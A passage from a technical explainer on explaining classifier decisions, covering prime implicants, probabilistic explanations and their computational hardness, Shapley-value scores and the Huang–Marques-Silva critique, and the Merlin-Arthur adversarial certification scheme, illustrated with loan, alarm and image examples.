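Looser relations between features have the same effect. Suppose guarantors only vouch for people with a steady income. Anyone with a guarantor then gets the loan, so x3 = 1 alone brings the entropy to zero. But the prime implicant for an applicant with a steady income and a guarantor is still {1,3}, because the classifier would refuse an application with a guarantor and no steady income. Such an application has probability zero, so it doesn't affect the mutual information, but an implicant must hold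 for every possible input, however improbable.

Abductive explanations under constraints narrow the gap by considering only possible inputs. With the constraint that a guarantor implies a steady income, {3} is enough. If the constraints allow exactly the inputs with positive probability, the proof again works in both directions, so a set fixes the output on every possible input if and only if it leaves no uncertainty about the output. The explanation must still hold for every possible input, however improbable.

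Constraints also allow explanations that give little information about the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both "woman" and "pregnant" are minimal explanations, but the second adds nothing, because every pregnant person in the data is a woman. The number of such explanations can be very large. Suppose a classifier uses only one feature, and that feature is present exactly when at least 10 of 20 others are. For an input with every feature present, any 10 of the 20 form a minimal explanation, so there are 184,756 explanations in addition to the one feature the classifier uses.

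Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies, and discard any explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. "Woman" then replaces "pregnant", and the feature that the classifier uses replaces the 184,756 combinations. The rule doesn't help when another feature is an exact copy of the one the classifier uses, because both cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud then keep either one, which may be the feature the classifier ignores.

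Accounting for constraints makes the computation much harder. Checking only a sample of possible inputs reduces the computation, but the explanations then lose a property that keeps them consistent with one another across decisions.

### Accepting a small chance of error

Guaranteeing a decision can take many more features than making it nearly certain. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the classifier returns 1 if the weights of the features present add up to at least 1,250. For an input with every feature present, an implicant needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if the hidden features are set by independent fair coin tosses, the first feature alone gives a precision above 0.999999, because about 500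 of the others will be present.

A probabilistic implicant is a set with a precision of at least δ, a threshold chosen by the user. Such sets are often called anchors, after the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses an approved bank loan to show how allowing some exceptions can shorten an explanation. A guarantee might need six conditions, including the applicant's citizenship and the age of the account. Income and the ratio of debt to income might be enough if the user accepts a different decision for 2% of the applicants who match on both.

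Precision also limits the remaining uncertainty. With two classes and a precision p of at least 1/2, the entropy at x_S is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With C classes, the errors may fall on any of C − 1 labels, which adds at most (1 − p) log₂(C − 1) bits. The table gives the largest possible uncertainty for several thresholds.

| Precision at least | Log loss at most, in bits | Entropy at most, two classes | Entropy at most, ten classes |
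|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.811 | 1.604 |
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 0.786 |
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.286 | 0.445 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy columns can be read only from precision to entropy, because with two classes an entropy of 0.286 bits can mean a precision of 0.95 or 0.05. Each log loss corresponds to one precision, so finding the smallest set with a precision of at least 0.95 is the same as finding the smallest one with a log loss of at most 0.074 bits. This task is also a rate-distortion problem. Macdonald and colleagues point out that a set for a two-class decision has a precision of at least δ exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2.

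### What an average hides

Suppose 1,000 applicants share the visible values x_S, and the bank grants a loan to 999 of them. The remaining uncertainty about the decision is only 0.011 bits. But the one refused applicant, who has the most reason to ask for an explanation, gets one whose features suggest that the loan was approved. For that applicant, the explanation has a precision of 0.001 and a log loss of almost 10 bits.

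An average does limit how often this can happen. If the average log loss is 0.01 bits, at most 1% of inputs can have a precision below one half, because each of these has a log loss above 1 bit. By the same reasoning, at most 13.5% can have a precision below 0.95. But no average above zero rules out every bad case. Requiring δ = 0.95 for each input does, although some inputs may then need long explanations.

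### Why deletion fails below certainty

Finding a set with a precision of at least δ for one input is harder than finding an implicant, because showing another feature can lower the precision. For the applicant with income and savings but no guarantor, (1,1,0), showing the income gives a precision of 3/4. Also showing that there is no guarantor lowers it to 1/2, and showing the savings as well raises it to 1.

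This breaks the deletion procedure. Suppose a form has two boxes, each ticked independently by one applicant in ten, and a check passes the form if both boxes are ticked or both are empty. For a form with both boxes ticked, showing both gives a precision of 1, but showing only one gives 0.1, because the other box is probably empty. With δ = 0.8, deletion therefore stops at two features, even though the empty set has a precision of 0.82 because most forms have neither box ticked and pass. The example also gives a reason to set δ well above the frequency of the most common output, since otherwise an explanation with no features may qualify.

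Bassan and colleagues prove that the precision of a fixed set of features, averaged over all inputs, never falls when a feature is added. The same is true of mutual information, and if the features are independent, both also show increasing returns. Deletion can therefore find a minimal set that serves all inputs. When the probabilities come from a data set, it does so in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding a minimal set for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with the same data.

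The result for all inputs is less useful than it sounds when there are many features. As with estimates from counting, visible values get a perfect score when no two records share them, and we may learn nothing from that score about the next applicant.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem of deciding whether an input has a set of at most k features with a precision of at least δ. It proves that this problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP when 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. The problem is hard because there are many sets to try, and computing the exact precision of a single set means counting the completions that keep the output. The proof concerns Boolean circuits, which neural networks can reproduce.

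Sampling removes most of the difficulty of checking a set's precision. A sample of 21,973 random completions is enough to tell a precision of 0.95 from one below 0.94 and be right at least two times out of three. Finding a small set is still hard. Showing all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor, d^(1−α) for any α above 0, even if it may miss the required precision by a fixed margin.

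The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. Each variable of the formula becomes a group of features and counts as true only if the whole group is present. The classifier also has a long block of extra features and returns 1 if the formula is true or the whole block is present. The input to explain has every feature present. Showing a group makes its variable true, and hiding it makes the variable almost certainly false, because random values rarely make a whole group present.

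If some assignment makes the formula true, a small set of groups is enough to explain the output. Otherwise, only the block can produce a 1, and the explanation needs nearly all of it. An algorithm that could tell a small explanation from a very large one would therefore solve the problem of whether a formula can be true, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

Later work found similar barriers for simpler models. The table combines the results listed by Subercaseaux and colleagues, Koriche and colleagues, and Bassan and colleagues. In it, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time.

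| Classifier | Any prime implicant | Smallest implicant | Smallest set with precision at least δ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | easy | easy | hard exactly, easy with a small tolerance in δ |
| Decision tree | easy | NP-hard | hard, even approximately |
| Random forest or neural network | needs a solver | harder still | hard, even approximately |

In a decision tree, the features tested on the path to the answer already form an implicant, and deleting the unnecessary ones quickly makes it prime. Finding the smallest prime implicant is hard, which is surprising because people usually regard decision trees as interpretable. When δ is below 1, even finding a set from which no feature can be removed is hard.

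Wäldchen and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results. People regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice, and the proofs use classifiers built to be difficult. Still, the results mean that a fast method for neural networks must give up part of the guarantee.

### Ways round the hardness

Anchors uses a greedy search and doesn't guarantee a small set. In the Anchors paper, experiments and a user study showed that short sets with high precision help people understand a model. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) points out that for some classifiers, the smallest implicants have two features on average, but the Anchors search returns a set that grows in proportion to the total number of features.

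Their own algorithm builds on decision trees, where the path to each answer explains it. A tree that imitates a complex classifier may be too large to build, but explaining one input takes only one path. The algorithm builds this path one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that makes the output most stable when the others change at random. It then samples completions to check the set's precision, and returns nothing if the set fails. The explanation's size and the running time are polynomial in the average size of the classifier's smallest implicants, and the explanation's size doesn't depend on the total number of features.

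The algorithm succeeds for most inputs but not all, and an applicant with an unusual file may be one of those it fails on. The size of its explanation is measured against the average for the classifier, so the set may be much larger than the smallest one for the input at hand. The proof assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to take either value, so it doesn't cover the correlated features of most real data. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) notes that the sets the algorithm returns may have exceptions, so they are not true implicants.

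For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this hardness by allowing a small tolerance in δ. A bank customer who asks for 95% precision will hardly mind getting 94.9997%. The algorithm picks its precision target at random from a small range around δ, which makes it unlikely to hit a borderline case that sampling cannot settle. It then ranks the features by how strongly their values in x push towards the actual output, and takes as many from the top as it needs to reach the target. Suppose a model has weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5, and the input is (1,0,0,1,1). Features 1 and 3 push hardest towards the output of 1, feature 3 because its weight is negative and its value is 0. Together they give a precision of 7/8, the best of any pair. The method also assumes that the bits are independent and evenly distributed.

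Koriche and colleagues replace the set with a short linear formula that has at most k non-zero weights and gives exactly the classifier's output at x. For a customer with an 8% interest rate, it might show that a low debt ratio takes 3 points off and a short credit history adds 11. They count an input as an error if the formula gives it the same total as x but the classifier gives it a different output. Minimising this error is also NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so they minimise the formula's ordinary prediction error near x instead. The first error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the second, where σ sets how close to x the test inputs stay. For k = 5, the factor is 1.28 at σ = 3 but 32 at σ = 0, where the test inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, so the guarantee is useful only near x. In their experiments, the formulas had a lower error of the first kind than LIME's.

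Another option is to change the classifier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to output a short sufficient set along with each prediction. This approach doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### Why implicants of neural networks are so large

An implicant must guarantee the decision whatever values the hidden features take, including values chosen to deceive the classifier. Other researchers have shown that a small printed patch placed in a photograph can make a neural network return a different class. *Interactive Classification 1* concludes that a prime implicant of a neural network must cover almost the whole input, because if a large area stays hidden, one of its possible completions contains such a patch and changes the output.

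This conclusion is argued rather than measured, and the patches alone don't quite prove it. Showing 16 evenly spaced pixels of a 224 × 224 image would put at least one shown pixel in every 50 × 50 patch. But a patch with one wrong pixel would probably still work, and an attacker could also alter pixels scattered across the image. The conclusion is therefore plausible for ordinary image classifiers, though a network trained to resist such changes could have smaller implicants.

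The changed images are valid inputs, so the large implicant is correct. But it isn't very informative, because it reflects the network's weakness to manipulation more than its reasons for the decision. Under a realistic distribution of photographs, such patches are extremely unlikely, so knowing a few regions can leave very little uncertainty about the decision.

### When to prefer which

A prime implicant is the better explanation when one exception would matter and people can enter any combination of values. For example, an inspector might need proof that no values in a form's hidden fields could have changed a refusal. A solver must also be able to handle the model, which could be a decision tree, a set of rules or a moderately sized tree ensemble. If some combinations of values are impossible, the solver needs the constraints that exclude them, and the explanation should list those constraints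 because the guarantee depends on them.

A minimum precision suits people who want a short explanation of the decision in their own case and can accept a stated rate of exceptions. The explanation should also include how the hidden features varied. Mutual information is better for choosing one set for a whole population, or for data such as photographs, where real inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and an implicant would include nearly every feature.

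The two methods are often worth combining. One can choose a short set by its log loss, then use a solver to search for an input that has the same visible values but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the set is an implicant. If it finds one, a person can judge whether that input could really occur. A realistic counterexample gives the reader a specific case where the explanation fails.

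## Shapley values, for when every feature needs a score

An explanation that consists of a set of features doesn't show which of them matter most. A rejected applicant may want to know which entry on the form counted most, and an engineer may want to rank all 200 inputs of a model. Both need a score for each feature. The most popular scores are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the 1950s to divide the worth of a cooperative game among its players, which in an explanation are the features.

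### Averaging over every order

The starting point is a characteristic function v(S), which assigns a worth to every feature set S. Suppose we reveal the features one at a time in a random order and credit each feature with the change in v(S) when it appears. The Shapley value of feature j is its average credit over all orders:

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S and j) − v(S)], summing over all sets S that do not contain j.

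Here d is the number of features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j. No other rule has all four of these properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Sensitivity: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two characteristic functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

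SHAP, the program that made these scores popular, sets v(S) to the expected output given the visible values. The loan classifier is f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), and the applicant from the earlier example, (1,1,0), has a steady income and savings but no guarantor. The expected output is 3/8 before any feature is visible and 1 when all of them are. The table shows each feature's credit in the six possible orders.

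| Order | Steady income (x1) | Savings (x2) | No guarantor (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.292 | −0.083 |

The averages add up to 0.625, the difference between 1 and 3/8. The missing guarantor has a negative score because it makes a loan less likely until the savings are known.

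An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set, and with 40 features each score involves over 500 billion sets. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, point out that the weights favour very small and very large sets. A feature is equally likely to take any position in the ordering, so every set size gets the same total weight, and the few very small or very large sets each get a bigger share. With 40 features, about 0.1% of the sets carry half of the total weight, but covering 90% takes more than half of the sets.

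Programs usually estimate the scores from a sample, and the estimates can be poor. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs from six data sets with yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked all the features correctly for only 113 inputs.

### What v(S) should measure

The axioms determine how to divide the credit among features, but they leave the choice of v(S) open. Blücher and colleagues argue that for a classifier, v(S) should be the logarithm of the class's probability given x_S. Independent pieces of evidence about a class multiply, so their logarithms add, whereas the expected output mixes their contributions. With base-2 logarithms, each score is the average number of bits by which a feature lowers the log loss.

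Watson and colleagues propose another function, minus the entropy of the output given x_S. It measures how certain a reader becomes, whether or not the reader is right. The three functions give the applicant (1,1,0) these scores:

| v(S) | Steady income | Savings | No guarantor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 0.417 | 0.292 | −0.083 | 0.625 |
| Log probability of the actual decision, in bits | 1.000 | 0.708 | −0.292 | 1.415 |
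| Minus the entropy, in bits | 0.516 | 0.422 | 0.016 | 0.954 |

Entropy gives even the missing guarantor a positive score, so log probability is better for explaining a decision that has already been made.

If the classifier returns class probabilities instead of a label, v(S) can be the negative of the expected message length that L2X minimises. The SHAP-KL method uses the negative of the related Kullback-Leibler divergence, and Watson and colleagues prove that this gives the same Shapley values.

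### Dividing the mutual information

For scores that describe the classifier on all inputs, we can use mutual information itself as the characteristic function:

v(S) = I(Y; X_S).

For the loan classifier, the sets {1}, {2}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} carry 0.549, 0.049, 0.704, 0.204 and 0.954 bits, and feature 3 is interchangeable with feature 2. Income comes first in a third of all orders, second in a third and last in a third. Its score is therefore

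(0.549 + 0.656 + 0.750) / 3 = 0.651 bits.

Savings and a guarantor score 0.151 bits each. Apart from rounding, the three scores add up to 0.954 bits, the entropy of the decision. None of them can be negative, because adding a feature never lowers the mutual information.

These scores are also the averages of the log-probability scores over all inputs. For a fixed set S, the average of log₂ P(f(x) | x_S) is I(Y; X_S) minus the constant H(Y), which cancels when we subtract one set's worth from another's. Shapley values are linear in the sets' worths, so averaging the scores over inputs gives the same result as computing them from the average worths. The applicant's 1.000 bit for a steady income is therefore one of the values that average to 0.651.

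SAGE, a method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee published in 2020, uses this link to estimate the scores without computing the mutual information of any set. It takes an input, reveals its features in a random order, and records how much each one lowers the log loss. For (1,1,0) and the order 2, 1, 3, the log loss falls from 1.415 bits to 1 and then to 0, so savings get 0.415 bits, income gets 1 and the missing guarantor gets 0. Over many inputs and orders, the averages approach 0.651 for income and 0.151 each for savings and the guarantor.

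SAGE normally measures the loss against true labels. Explaining the classifier requires using its own outputs as the labels instead. The scores then divide the mutual information among the features only if the hidden features are drawn from their conditional distribution given the visible ones.

### Scoring what makes a classifier unsure

Watson and colleagues were mainly interested in why a model is more certain about some inputs than others. Suppose one feature determines the average of an outcome and another determines how widely it varies around that average. Ordinary Shapley values give all the credit to the first feature, but you need the second to know how far to trust a prediction.

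In their experiments, v(S) is the average entropy of the model's class probabilities over the ways to complete the visible values. For example, the earlier classifier assigns "grant" a probability of 0.9 when a certain bit is 1 and 0.6 when it is 0, and both values are equally common. The entropies are 0.469 and 0.971 bits, which average 0.720. For an input in which the bit is 1, the bit scores 0.469 − 0.720 = −0.251. The score is negative because the classifier is more certain than average when the bit is 1.

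This differs from the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the classifier predicts a loan with certainty for half of the completions and a refusal with certainty for the other half, the averaged prediction leaves a reader with 1 bit of uncertainty, but v(S) is 0 because each prediction is certain. Every score is therefore 0 for a classifier that returns only a label. The method explains the uncertainty in the classifier's predictions, whereas dividing the mutual information among the features explains the classifier's output.

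The researchers also split the uncertainty into two parts using an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The average entropy of the individual models measures noise in the data. The rest of the total entropy comes from disagreement between the models, which more training data might resolve.

The clearest test used artificial data with ten features, five affecting only the average outcome and five affecting only its variance. With 2,000 training examples, the variance features' scores for the predicted average clustered around zero, as did the average features' scores for the variance. The researchers then trained on 5,000 examples and deleted up to half of the values at random. With half missing, ranking the features by score still separated relevant features from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.682, where guessing gives 0.5.

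In another test, the researchers added a little noise to one feature in each of four medical and scientific data sets. The noisy feature got large positive or negative scores, which would help an engineer find the input that had changed. The results on images and text are weaker evidence, because they were judged by eye. On handwritten digits, for example, the upper loop of a 9 lowered the uncertainty between 4 and 9, while the odd angle of an 8 raised the uncertainty between 3 and 8.

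Watson and colleagues also provide a range for each feature's scores. They fit the model on half the data, compute Shapley values on the other half, and cut off the most extreme values at both ends. A new input's score falls within the remaining range with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A narrow range around zero suggests that the feature might be unnecessary, but does not prove it.

### Why the top k scores may not form the best set

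The k features with the highest scores may not make a good short explanation. Suppose a bank's classifier returns a decision A and a flag B for a manual check. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, B is 1 for one application in ten, and the two are independent. The application form's three entries are A, an exact copy of A, and B.

The output has 1.469 bits of entropy, 1 from A and 0.469 from B. In half of all orders, A comes before its copy and gets the whole bit, and in the other half the copy gets it. A and its copy therefore score 0.5 each, and B scores 0.469.

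| Set of two features | Sum of their scores | Information in the set, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A and B | 0.969 | 1.469 |

A and its copy have the two highest scores, so selecting the top two features gives no information about B. Greedy selection avoids this mistake by taking A or its copy first and then B, since the remaining copy adds nothing.

With a second copy of A, even the feature with the highest score is no longer the most informative. A and its two copies split one bit and score 0.333 each, so B ranks first with 0.469 bits, although A or either copy alone provides a full bit.

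A threshold does not help either. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, use Shapley values to divide the training error of a linear classifier among its features. They keep either the top k features or every feature whose score is more than an equal share of the error made without features. If we apply the second rule to information, the threshold is 0.490 bits, an equal share of 1.469 bits among three features, so we keep both copies and drop B.

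### What the scores offer in return

Shapley values share credit among features that can substitute for one another. This is useful when readers need to know about substitutes, which a program that selects a set of features may leave out. A and its copy get equal scores, as do savings and a guarantor.

Shapley values don't require choosing k in advance. The scores cover every feature and add up to a known total, so a reader can stop anywhere in the list. However, the scores of the features read so far do not add up to the information in those features, as the two copies show.

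Shapley values can also detect features that are informative only in combination. When the output is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, each feature scores 0.5 bits. The extra feature that misled greedy selection, which the classifier ignores but which matches the output 60% of the time, scores 0.019 bits. The two features the classifier uses then score 0.490 bits each, so the two highest-scoring features are the best pair in this example.

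### High scores for features in no prime implicant

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can mislead people about single decisions. They call a feature relevant to a decision if at least one of the decision's prime implicants contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. The loan applicant (1,1,0) is a mild example. The only prime implicant is {1,2}, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant, but its Shapley value under SHAP's characteristic function is −0.083.

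An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. We can picture it as an alarm with a mute switch (x1) and three sensors (x2, x3 and x4). The alarm sounds if the switch is off and exactly one sensor is triggered. The input to explain is (0,0,0,0), where the switch is off, no sensor is triggered and the alarm is silent.

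The only prime implicant is {2,3,4}. If no sensor has been triggered, the alarm stays silent whatever the switch's position, so the switch is irrelevant. The table shows the probability of an alarm with and without knowledge of the switch, when each feature is an independent fair bit.

| Sensors already visible | Switch hidden | Switch visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
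| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three sensors, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 0.172. Each sensor scores −0.120. The switch therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, even though it is the only feature that no prime implicant contains.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, proves that such classifiers exist for any number of features that is four or more. To build one, they take a function that returns 1 only for inputs that differ from the input being explained in exactly one feature, then add a switch that can turn the function off.

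How often this happens depends on how strictly one defines the fault. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four binary features that can return both outputs. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 1.9% of the functions, and for about 0.16% of all inputs.

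The intermediate fault also occurs in real classifiers. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs to the first tree and about 17% of inputs to the second. For one patient, the absence of a certain rash was irrelevant but scored −0.143, while the absence of vomiting, which belonged to a prime implicant, scored only 0.045.

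### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the sign of the score explains the result. Knowing that the mute switch is off makes an alarm more likely, so the switch's positive score counts against the silence that occurred. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent, and that changing it is never necessary to set the alarm off.

The score accurately measures how the switch affects a partly informed reader's expectations, but someone who ranks features by absolute value will conclude that the switch is the main reason for the silence. The conflict is easier to see if we score the log probability of the actual output, because the switch then gets −0.387 bits and each sensor gets 0.229. The switch now ranks last by signed score but still first by absolute value.

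Another reply is that Shapley values and prime implicants measure different things, so they need not agree. But Huang and Marques-Silva find it hard to see what the scores could mean that would not mislead people. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped introduce these scores in a 2010 paper and promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. They also prove that a smallest change to the input that alters the output never involves an irrelevant feature. For example, triggering one sensor is enough to sound the alarm.

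The disagreement is largely about the word "influence". The axiom gives a score of 0 to features that never change v(S), and the switch changes it, so the scores break no axiom. But the 2010 promise is false if influence means helping to determine this particular decision. Watson and colleagues, who use Shapley values themselves, acknowledge that a large score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be important.

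The objection is weaker against scores that divide the mutual information over all inputs. The switch then scores 0.263 bits and each sensor 0.144, which is reasonable because the switch alone can silence the alarm in every situation. More generally, if the features are independent and every input is possible, a feature scores 0 exactly when the classifier never uses it. These unused features are exactly the ones that appear in no prime implicant of any decision.

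Huang and Marques-Silva also considered whether a different version of Shapley values would avoid the fault. In their first experiments, replacing hidden features with fixed baseline values made the fault more common. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Corrected scores

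Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the characteristic function, not Shapley's way of dividing credit. Their simplest example is a model with two binary features that returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns −1/2 if x2 is 0 and 3/2 if x2 is 1. For the input (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, but the Shapley values computed with SHAP's characteristic function are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

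This happens because the expected output is an average that uses the outputs as numerical amounts, so increases and decreases can cancel out. The average is 0.75 when no feature is visible and 1.25 when only x2 is visible. Revealing x1 raises the first average by 0.25 and lowers the second by 0.25.

One correction replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output being explained and 0 otherwise. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) uses this replacement, called a similarity predicate, and extends the objection to models that return numbers. The predicate's expected value is the precision of the visible set. If every input is possible, the precision is 1 exactly when the set is an implicant. In the two-feature example, x1 then scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0. Using the log probability instead gives x1 a score of one bit and x2 a score of 0.

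Precision doesn't fix the alarm example, because with two outputs it only reverses the sign of every score. To guarantee that irrelevant features score 0, v(S) has to depend on whether S is an implicant. Létoffé and colleagues describe corrected scores of this kind. The simplest such characteristic function is 1 if S is an implicant and 0 otherwise. The mute switch then scores 0 and each sensor scores 1/3. For the loan applicant (1,1,0), income and savings score 1/2 each and the missing guarantor scores 0.

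Political scientists measure voting power this way. A coalition either wins or loses, and a voter's score, called a power index, depends on how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) develops the connection between power indices and sets of features that guarantee a decision.

The drawback of the correction is that it gives no credit to sets that nearly guarantee the decision. A steady income alone gives the applicant a 75% chance of a loan, compared with 50% for savings alone, but the two features get equal corrected scores. For an image classifier whose only implicant was the whole image, every pixel would get the same score. The correction is therefore most useful where prime implicants are short, as in small decision trees.

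It can also take much more computation. In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for one family of logical circuits, exact Shapley values based on the expected output take only polynomial time, while deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant would settle whether the feature is relevant, so no polynomial-time method can compute such a score for this family unless P = NP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* identifies types of classifiers for which the new scores are easier to compute. It also proposes changes to existing SHAP programs that remove some known faults with almost no loss of speed.

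Instead of using Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all the prime implicants of a decision and scoring each feature by how often it occurs in them, giving more weight to shorter implicants. Irrelevant features then score 0, but the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues had argued more generally in *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, sets just large enough to determine the output, aim at different correct explanations, and that sometimes neither gives a complete view of a decision. For the applicant with a steady income, savings and a guarantor, (1,1,1), the Shapley values based on the expected output are 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083. These scores don't show that either savings or a guarantor would have been enough with the steady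 income. The prime implicant {1,2} alone leaves out the guarantor. Listing both {1,2} and {1,3} next to the scores gives the applicant all of this information.

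## Guaranteeing the information with an adversary instead of a model of the data

Any model of how the hidden features vary can be wrong by an unknown amount. The Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues does not use such a model. It trains three programs against one another. Two error rates, measured on ordinary test inputs, then give a lower bound on the information in the chosen features. The bound also depends on two quantities that are hard or impossible to measure.

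The design comes from interactive proof systems in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover sends evidence to a weaker verifier, who checks it. Here the verifier is a classifier called Arthur, which receives only a few features of an input and returns a class or "don't know". The features come from one of two selectors, Merlin, which picks features that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana, which picks features of the same input that lead Arthur to a wrong one. Both selectors receive the whole input and may show at most k features, and Arthur has no information about which selector chose them. Merlin's selection, called a certificate, consists of the visible features with their positions and values, and serves as the explanation of Arthur's decision.

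### Why a private code fails

Suppose every photograph shows either a boat or an island, and sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Without Morgana, Merlin can use output encoding, showing a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur then classifies every photograph correctly from patches that carry no information about the class.

Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat, so that Arthur returns "island". Arthur can avoid these errors only by returning "don't know" for both sea and sky, but then he also returns "don't know" for Merlin's patches. Training therefore pushes Merlin towards patches that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

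Arthur is a neural network that learns from both selectors at once. Its loss for each input is

(1 − γ) · log [1 / P(correct class)] + γ · log [1 / (P(correct class) + P("don't know"))],

where the first part uses Merlin's features and the second uses Morgana's. A larger γ makes Arthur more cautious. The selectors can be networks that learn to produce masks, or optimisers that search for a mask for each input separately. Training may still end with uninformative features, just as ordinary training may end with an inaccurate classifier. In both cases, people check the result on test data.

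### What to measure and what to guarantee

Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share of inputs for which Morgana's features don't lead Arthur to choose the wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success. Wäldchen and colleagues compute both for each of the two classes and use the worse result. We write ε_c for the completeness error and ε_s for the soundness error.

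The guarantee is about the average precision of Merlin's certificates. If c(x) is the class of input x and M(y) is the certificate that Merlin picks for input y, then

Pr(M) = average over y of P(c(X) = c(y) | X contains M(y)).

The probability covers every input that contains the certificate, including those for which Merlin would show a different certificate, so using the choice of features as a code doesn't raise it. In the boat example, the code has a completeness of 100% but an average precision of 1/2.

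For two classes, an average precision above 1/2 limits the remaining entropy and so gives a lower bound on the information. But even with an average precision of 0.97, up to 6% of inputs could have a certificate that favours the wrong class, and up to 30% could have one with a precision below 0.9.

### When the adversary is perfect

The simpler of the two main theorems assumes that Morgana finds a misleading certificate whenever one exists. Take any Merlin and the Arthur that does best with it. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin's features don't produce the correct class or because Morgana's produce the wrong one. The theorem states that once these inputs are removed, Merlin's certificates determine the class of the rest with certainty.

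To prove this, suppose two of the remaining inputs, x and y, belong to different classes, but x contains the certificate that Merlin shows for y. Arthur returns y's class for this certificate, since y is not a failure. Morgana could then show the same certificate for x and get the wrong class, so x would be a failure and we would already have set it aside.

A perfect Morgana is realistic for small tables, where a program can try every set of features. But the theorem doesn't cover the inputs we set aside, and even very few of these can make the certificates worthless.

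### Fish, fruit and asymmetric feature correlation

Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a data set of 14 images:

| Class | Images with one item | Image with many items |
|---|---|---|
| A | six, each with a different fish | one, with all six fruits |
| B | six, each with a different fruit | one, with all six fish |

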